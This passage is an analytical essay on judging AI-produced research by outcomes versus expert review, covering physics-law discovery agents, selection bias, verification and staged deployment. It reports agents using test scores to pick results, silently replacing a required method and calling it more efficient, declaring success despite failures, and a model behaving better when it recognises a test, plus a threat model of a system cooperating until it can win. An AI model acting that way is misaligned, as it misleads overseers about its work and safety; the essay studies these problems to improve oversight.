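One of the two checks Eulig proposes is to test the explanation in a different regime. The judge works out which particle should have the larger value, according to the agent's explanation, at a distance the agent did not use to support it, and then looks at the data there. For example, a Gemini Flash agent argued that light from electrons is more spread out than light from muons at every distance. In its own data this was true at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. At 20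 metres the spread was 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the rule failed.

This check flagged four of the seven cases. It missed the three agents that had used a fraction of each event's duration. Their explanation of why the measure worked was wrong, but the check didn't catch it because they had noticed the effect fading and had correctly limited their claims to short distances.

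The other check is to recompute the result with a measure already known to be sound. In those three agents' data, the early fraction is larger for muons, which contradicts their explanation. This check flagged all three, but the judge has to know the right measure in advance.

Eulig designed both checks after he had classified the episodes, so their success in all seven cases does not show how many new mistakes they would catch. An explanation can also pass both checks and still be wrong.

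For a new discovery, the recomputation would bring back a form of Collins's circle, because the judge would need to know the right measure to tell whether the agent had the wrong one, and the right measure is what the research is trying to find. Testing the explanation in a new regime does not require knowing the answer, but it does require trustworthy data from that regime. Eulig had a simulator that physicists already trust. If the data came from a real instrument in unfamiliar conditions, a defender of the explanation could blame a failed prediction on the instrument.

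Sometimes the defender would be right. One of the four flagged agents, another Gemini Flash, had argued that light from muons is more spread out, but its own run at 25 metres showed the reverse. When Eulig combined this run with the others, muons again had the wider spread, so the reversal was probably due to chance. The agent was still wrong to call its measure robust while dismissing data that appeared to contradict it, but a judge should repeat the test before rejecting an explanation because of a failed prediction.

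A judge could also test the three remaining explanations without knowing the right measure. The judge could randomly discard photons from the electron events until they had as many as the muon events, then recalculate the agents' measure. If the electrons lost their lead, the number of photons must have produced it. The judge would first have to suspect that the number of photons mattered, as biologists had to suspect the chemicals with mesosomes, but would not need to know the correct explanation.

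### Good predictions from the wrong law

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tested whether an agent that predicts new data accurately has found the right law. The tests used simulated worlds, some with familiar laws and others with altered ones. A Claude-based agent received a table of observations with neutral labels and had to report an equation. The grading software used the equation to predict a later part of the same motion and a motion with a new starting point. It separately checked whether the equation matched the hidden law.

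| World | How Chauhan altered the law | Predicted well | Found the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | Force grows as speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force weakens as distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | Force grows as stretch to the power 1.3, not 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | The restoring force has an extra term that depends on the angle | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

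In one drag world, the agent's own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar power of 1 because that was simpler. Its predictions still passed. If the two drag laws agree at a speed of 1, they give forces of 1.10 and 1.16 at a speed of 1.1, which are hard to tell apart, and forces of 4 and 9.2 at a speed of 4. New data from speeds near 1 would therefore do little to show which law is right, just as a short voyage did little to show whether lemons or limes worked better against scurvy.

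In three of the gravity worlds, the agent found the right law but predicted badly. Chauhan suggests that small numerical errors may have built up over several orbits. If an agent gets the length of an orbit wrong by 1 per cent, for instance, its predicted position after ten orbits is off by a tenth of an orbit, or 36 degrees. Someone who judged only the predictions would have accepted the wrong law of drag and rejected the right law of gravity.

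The study is unfinished, as Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned runs, of which the software graded 22. Twenty of these used altered laws and only two used familiar laws, out of 30 planned. The results therefore cannot show whether agents do worse when a law conflicts with what they learned in training, and Chauhan does not claim that they do. One of the two worlds missing from the table also had a fault. Agents kept finding a conserved quantity in it that the designer had not intended, so even someone who invents a world may not know all the right answers about it.

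Tests of other models have also found that good predictions and good explanations do not always go together. According to *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), GPT-5.5 used flexible equations to predict the behaviour of invented worlds quickly, while Claude Opus 4.7 explained the strangest worlds better. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Max fitted data on how gold absorbs neutrons better than any other model, partly by adding a resonance that the data did not contain. On an optics problem, GPT-5.5 recovered the complete law but fitted the data less well than the best published method. These models are newer than Eulig's, so the problem has persisted, but the examples do not show how often it arises in ordinary research.

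It is also hard to decide what counts as the right explanation, because two people can describe the same law in different words. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has a sensible rule. An agent may describe the inner workings however it likes, but its law must correctly predict what would be observed in every experiment the rules allow. A judge can apply this rule without sharing the agent's concepts. But the test's designers know the hidden law and can work out what it predicts, whereas someone judging a new discovery can check only the experiments that people have done.

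### When the outcome is enough

Eulig accepts that people can often judge an AI system by outcomes alone. Suppose a sensor will only sort particles that pass 10 metres away, with the same energy and in the same ice as in the tests. The tests then show how often the three agents' measure will be right, and the false explanation about compact showers does no harm. Checking that explanation would take an expert's time without improving the sorting.

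He replies that scientific claims are meant to hold in conditions nobody has tested, so there are no held-back data from those conditions to check them against. He adds that a wrong explanation can hide a discovery, because a physicist who trusts it will not know which observations should be surprising.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different claims. "This measure separates the particles at 10 metres" needs only an outcome check, while "electrons have the sharper start" needs more. Someone who makes only the first claim still has to know whether conditions match those of the original check. If the sensor aged and began to miss most of the photons, the agents' measure would change even though the particles still passed 10 metres away. A user who believed the agents' explanation would have no reason to expect this. Regular tests with known particles would reveal the problem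 without any explanation, as long as somebody kept doing them.

### What only the record shows

Someone who cares only about the outcome still needs to know how the system selected it. In machine learning, researchers fit a program to training data, use validation data to choose between versions, and save the test data to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases. Choosing the version with the best test score would inflate that score, much as choosing the best thresholds inflated Levine's count of coincidences.

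Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them. They gave each system five candidate results ranked by training and validation scores. At first the top-ranked candidates also had the best test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, which should have made no difference to a fair choice.

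Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked candidate 78.5 per cent of the time before the reversal and 43.5 per cent afterwards. The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked candidate nearly half the time after the reversal. Both systems let the component that chooses between results see the test scores. Their designers could correct this by hiding the scores until the system has chosen, as in blind analysis. A reader who saw only the winning result could not detect the problem.

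In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a method that had learned the true rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no clear sign that either system had trained on the test data, but some scores exceeded this ceiling because the system had used only part of the data, or had made up its own, without saying so in the paper. An outsider could have seen from the score alone that something was wrong, but only because the researchers had built in a ceiling. Finding out what had gone wrong required the system's code and logs.

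They also asked a language model to look for five kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Their reported scores imply that, with the full record, it caught about 79 per cent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, roughly a third of those it flagged would have a flaw, so people would have to check its warnings.

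The researchers planted some of the flaws and gave the model specific rules for finding each kind, so it would probably do worse with unfamiliar ones. They studied only two systems, on one invented task about sequences of coloured shapes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code from two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

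A reader can miss errors even when the record is complete. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine AI research agents and finds that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A reader who only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would have accepted almost all of them, so readers have to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that AI auditors with the full record still missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to find.

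An honest and well-organised record does not make an explanation correct. The agents in Eulig's study had not hidden anything, and several had printed numbers in their own tables that contradicted their explanations, but somebody still had to compare the two.

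## Deciding when outcomes can replace expert judgement of AI research

Eulig could check his agents' explanations because he understood the physics. If AI systems do research that no available expert can follow, people will have to decide whether observing the outcomes is enough to rely on the results. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse it. If they always refuse, they give up much of what such systems could do for them.

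If the accelerator fails, people will notice and lose some money, but failures in research on making AI systems safe may be harder to notice and do more harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes a leading proposal to have AI agents do more and more of this safety research as they become more capable. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how well people can judge the results.

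### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that people could verify alignment research done by AI systems. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks he is probably wrong, because in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Some computing problems fit this description very well. Suppose an AI system claims that a table of numbers, C, is the product of two other tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check the claim, a judge can choose a random column *x* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(B*x*) with C*x*, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results will match by luck at most half the time, so a wrong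 answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks, each with a new random column. The judge does not need to know how the system found C, as long as the system could not predict which columns she would choose.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. If people can generally verify solutions, they can delegate almost anything. Wentworth's counterexample is also from computing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

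A customer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that does not obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. But this helps only if a simpler program exists and the customer's sense of what is obvious is reliable. Wentworth is more worried about cases in which something is searching for answers that will fool the judge. He also suspects that people underestimate how hard checking is, because they mostly delegate work they know how to check.

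Outcomes can verify some claims about computer security much better than others. If an AI system claims to have found a weakness in a program, it can prove this by breaking in, and the program's owner does not have to follow its reasoning. Safety claims are usually more like the claim that a program has no weaknesses, which a year without a break-in does much less to prove.

A similar argument appears in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike's proposal to build an AI system that can help find better alignment techniques. One commenter supposes that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A promising proposal chosen at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Even if five years of review reduced the number of promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, the chance would be only about 1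 in 10¹⁵.

These numbers are invented, and another commenter objects that the argument would apply equally to proposals written by people. Human researchers sometimes have good ideas because they do not choose at random from ideas that sound persuasive. This seems right, but it means people need to know how the AI system arrived at its proposal. Training a system to win reviewers' approval pushes it towards whatever persuades them, even when they are mistaken. A system trained to imitate existing research has less of this problem, though it may be less likely to go beyond that research.

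Leike replies that judges can afford to reject many good proposals if they accept very few bad ones, because an AI system can always produce more. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is good:

| Judge | Accepts good proposals | Accepts bad proposals | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Strict | 10 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 91 per cent |

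The strict judge needs about 1,000 proposals to find one good one, which may be affordable if AI systems write them cheaply. But if developers train those systems on her verdicts, the systems will learn what gets past her, and she may then accept more than 0.01 per cent of bad proposals.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods such as proofs. He hopes AI systems can do a great deal of this research and that the results will help people automate the rest safely. He calls the rest "conceptual" research, which people have to evaluate more as they evaluate philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where their record is worse. Einstein's theory of relativity required new concepts but would not be conceptual research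 in this sense, because other physicists could test it.

Carlsmith's division is more useful than a general claim about verification, but people still need to understand what they are testing. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he accepts that they have to interpret the tests and know enough about what they want to measure to notice when one measurement captures it better than another.

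Christiano also has less confidence in outcomes than his remark about verification might suggest. He thinks that people usually settle difficult technical arguments by seeing what works, but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. A product could therefore succeed for years without showing that anyone has solved alignment. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

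### Four kinds of outcome

Some AI research can be tested by its outcome, as a laser can be tested by whether it chars a board, and some cannot. To tell which, it helps to ask how soon the outcome appears, whether people can risk letting it happen, and whether they could recognise it.

Outcomes can most easily replace expert judgement when they are quick and measurable. One example is a mathematical proof that the system writes for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it answers the intended question, but nobody has to judge the proof. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that claims become easier to audit when a checker of this kind decides what counts as success. Few systems outside fields like mathematics work this way. Of the 24 research systems the paper covers, 83 per cent had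 released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Nine fed their results into their next attempts, and only one of these, which was older than today's language models, had an external check on its results within that loop.

Other outcomes take a long time to appear. Suppose an AI system invents a training method meant to keep an AI assistant reliable through ten years of updates. Its developers will want to know much sooner whether it works, so they might measure the assistant's behaviour after a month. This is a good substitute only if the causes of failure have had time to act. Scott's five-week winter journey was too short for that. Christiano adds that some harmful actions may have no recognisable consequences until many years later, when the world may be too complicated for people to judge them.

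Some methods are too dangerous to test directly. An AI system might propose a way of preventing a much more capable system from taking control of the computers it runs on. If people test the method on the capable system and the method fails, they may not get a second attempt. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn beforehand by producing similar failures in weaker systems and seeing which methods prevent them. These weaker systems are surrogates, like the electric pulses that physicists used on Weber's bars, so people also need a reason to think that the stronger system would fail in the same way.

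### Measuring honesty

Defining the fourth kind of outcome, such as whether an AI system is honest, requires using a disputed concept. A system is honest if it says what it believes, even when the belief is false. A test of general knowledge measures whether the system's answers are true, so an honest system with many false beliefs could fail it and a dishonest one could pass.

Researchers could instead ask a system a question in a neutral setting, then ask it again in a setting where a false answer would help it complete a task. If the answer changes from true to false, they count this as a lie. Anyone can check the count, but people may disagree about whether it measures dishonesty, much as Weber's critics could have agreed with him on the number of coincidences without agreeing on what they meant. The system may have been playing a role, or repeating what people usually say in each setting.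 Some would also deny that a computer program believes anything.

Now suppose that researchers build a lie detector that reads the system's internal activity, and calibrate it on questions whose answers they know. Christiano describes a difficulty that applies here. A system trained on human judgements may learn to predict what people would say, including their errors. The detector could therefore have learned either of two things:

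- whether the system's answer matches what the system takes to be true;
- whether the system's answer matches what a well-informed person would believe.

The two versions of the lie detector give the same reading on questions that people can answer correctly and the system also gets right, so asking more of these questions would not help tell the versions apart. They differ when the system has worked out something that people have not, which is when people would most want a lie detector.

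This is close to Collins's circle, because people would need a working detector to know which readings on the hard questions were correct. They can partly address this by recreating the problem with questions that a better-informed group can answer. One group calibrates the detector without seeing some important evidence, so some of its answers are wrong. A second group, which has seen that evidence, then checks whether the detector gives the correct answers or repeats the first group's mistakes. Researchers should reject a detector that repeats the mistakes. If it gives the correct answers, they have good evidence that it works on questions slightly beyond the first group's knowledge, and weaker evidence that it works on questions nobody can answer.

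### When a better score is not a better result

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI systems working as researchers had reduced ten target failures. Such a reduction seems quick to measure, but if success means fewer failures on a set of test questions, the score will fall whether the systems removed the cause of a failure or only its effect on those questions.

Suppose researchers want to reduce flattery in a model, and they measure it by counting how often the model agrees with a user's false statement. Training the model to correct mistakes would lower this count, as intended, but so would training it to disagree with everybody. The researchers could detect this second case by also counting how often the model rejects true statements. The model might also have learned the style of the test questions, so the researchers should write new ones in a different style,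 preferably after the AI system has finished its work.

Someone who understands flattery has to think of these alternatives, but they don't need to understand the training method. For this type of research, an outcome check could replace most of the expert judgement about how the method works, but not the judgement about what to count.

### Results that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues studied a harder case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions that people had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Dishonest reporting does not seem to be the reason, because the reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

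An outcome check would have found the same faults only if they affected something it measured. Rerunning the code would reveal a broken program or a number that nobody could reproduce, but not an uninteresting comparison or a conclusion broader than the experiments supported. An open-ended question has no agreed score, so there may be no outcome to compare with the authors' judgement. The authors could also have been too attached to their own approach. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail in this way.

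In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report using AI agents to attempt four machine-learning papers, three of which failed. In one of these, the agents were supposed to combine a model of an environment with a particular planning method. When the time limit interrupted training after 1 per cent of the steps, the coding agent rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method and described this as more efficient.

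Suppose the simpler program had achieved a high score. Someone who only wanted a program that performed well could have used it despite the agent's change of plan. But the score would have been no evidence for the planning method, because the program no longer contained it. Researchers would have discovered the omission if they had tried to run a control that removed only the planning method.

The fourth attempt led to a paper, one of 48 that a conference for research by AI systems accepted from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human expert assessed it, and it passed an audit of its code. But people had helped to choose the idea and edited the paper, partly to tone down claims that were too optimistic. Trehan and Chopra report that the agents had a recurring tendency to declare success despite obvious failures. Acceptance by reviewers is itself an expert judgement, so the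 paper's success does not show that people can do without expert judgement.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry about many small errors of this kind. They argue that alignment research contains "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument is plausible for conclusions that combine many separate judgements, although a well-chosen experiment could still catch some of the errors.

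### When a system recognises the test

An outcome check relies on a link between what people measure now and what will happen later. That link may not hold for an AI system, which, unlike a thermometer, might behave differently when someone is checking it.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But in its written reasoning, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

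A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and 0.5 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will record a rate of

0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 5.3 per cent.

Now suppose that training only makes the model better at recognising tests, so that it recognises 95 per cent of them. The recorded rate becomes

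0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 1.0 per cent.

The failure seems to have become about five times rarer in tests, but its rate in real use is still 10 per cent. More tests of the same type would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests.

The training of o3 may still have worked. A fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent is large, and some of it may well carry over to real use. But researchers cannot tell how much from these two figures alone. They also need to know how often the model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. If they rely on its written reasoning for this, they will miss cases in which it recognises a test without mentioning it.

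Testers have to keep an AI system from detecting when it is being tested, much as Chadwick, in Vienna, had to keep the people counting from knowing when he had cut off the alpha particles. Their task is harder than his because the system may have learned from a lot of writing about how people test AI systems, and because a safe test usually leaves out something that would be present in a dangerous situation.

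### Starting with small risks

One response is to introduce an AI system's discovery in stages. People first use it where a failure would be harmless, then use it for more important work if it succeeds. The early stages are real work, so the system has no artificial test to recognise.

Success in early trials limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, people can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, but a million further uses could still produce up to about 1,000 failures. That many failures may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs, but not if one failure could be catastrophic.

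The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the trials. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that a system with bad intentions might cooperate until it was confident that it could win, and then change suddenly. Low-risk stages would contain no examples of this change. Christiano answers that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that developers will probably train systems continuously as they become more capable instead of making one leap. If he is right, people can learn something about each stage from the one before it. Staged trials are therefore much better evidence against gradual failures than against failures that depend on the system having an opportunity.

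### Keeping some tests back

People can also keep some tests secret until the AI system has finished its work. This makes it harder for the system to fit its proposal to them, as the random columns did for the product of two tables. Held-out tests work best when the answer comes from nature or a later event. For example, an AI system could predict the results of experiments that laboratories have finished but not published.

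A held-out test loses much of its value if whoever is choosing between proposals can see the scores before deciding, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 could. An organisation could avoid this by giving the final tests to a separate group, which reports only whether the chosen method passed and then discards the tests it used.

Even when test questions are kept secret, an AI system can recognise that it is being tested, and the questions can measure the wrong thing. Judges can reduce the first problem by taking questions from ordinary work. To reduce the second, they can ask other AI systems to look for flaws in a proposal. A judge who could not have found a flaw may still be able to confirm it, especially if the system that found it can demonstrate it with an experiment. But systems that learned from similar data may all miss the same flaws, so their failure to find any may not show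 that the proposal is sound.

### Teaching the judges

If outcomes are too slow, too dangerous or too hard to define, people will need to understand at least part of the research. This may take longer than doing the research. A commenter on Leike's post gives the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. He guesses that designing it took only about a tenth of the effort already spent on learning what attacks a good cipher must resist. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers trust it because they understand many ways ciphers fail and have not been able to break it.

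An AI system that invented a new concept could help teach it to the judge. She would begin with examples whose outcomes she can already check, then use the concept to predict new outcomes without the system's help. If her predictions are no better than before, either she has not understood the concept or it is not very useful.

Good predictions would still not show that she can find errors. To test this, another group could give her 20 pieces of research, half of them with planted faults, and ask her which are faulty. Someone guessing would get at least 15 right about 2 per cent of the time. People other than the AI system's developers should choose the faults and keep them hidden from the system, because a system that taught her both the concept and the test could leave out its own mistakes.

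This would make the judge more trustworthy on faults like the planted ones. She might still miss a fault that nobody thought to plant, and a concept that predicts well in familiar cases can fail elsewhere, as acidity did for scurvy. She can reduce this risk by arranging a safe experiment where the new concept and the old ones predict different outcomes. She will need the new concept to choose the experiment, but people who have never learned it should be able to read the result.
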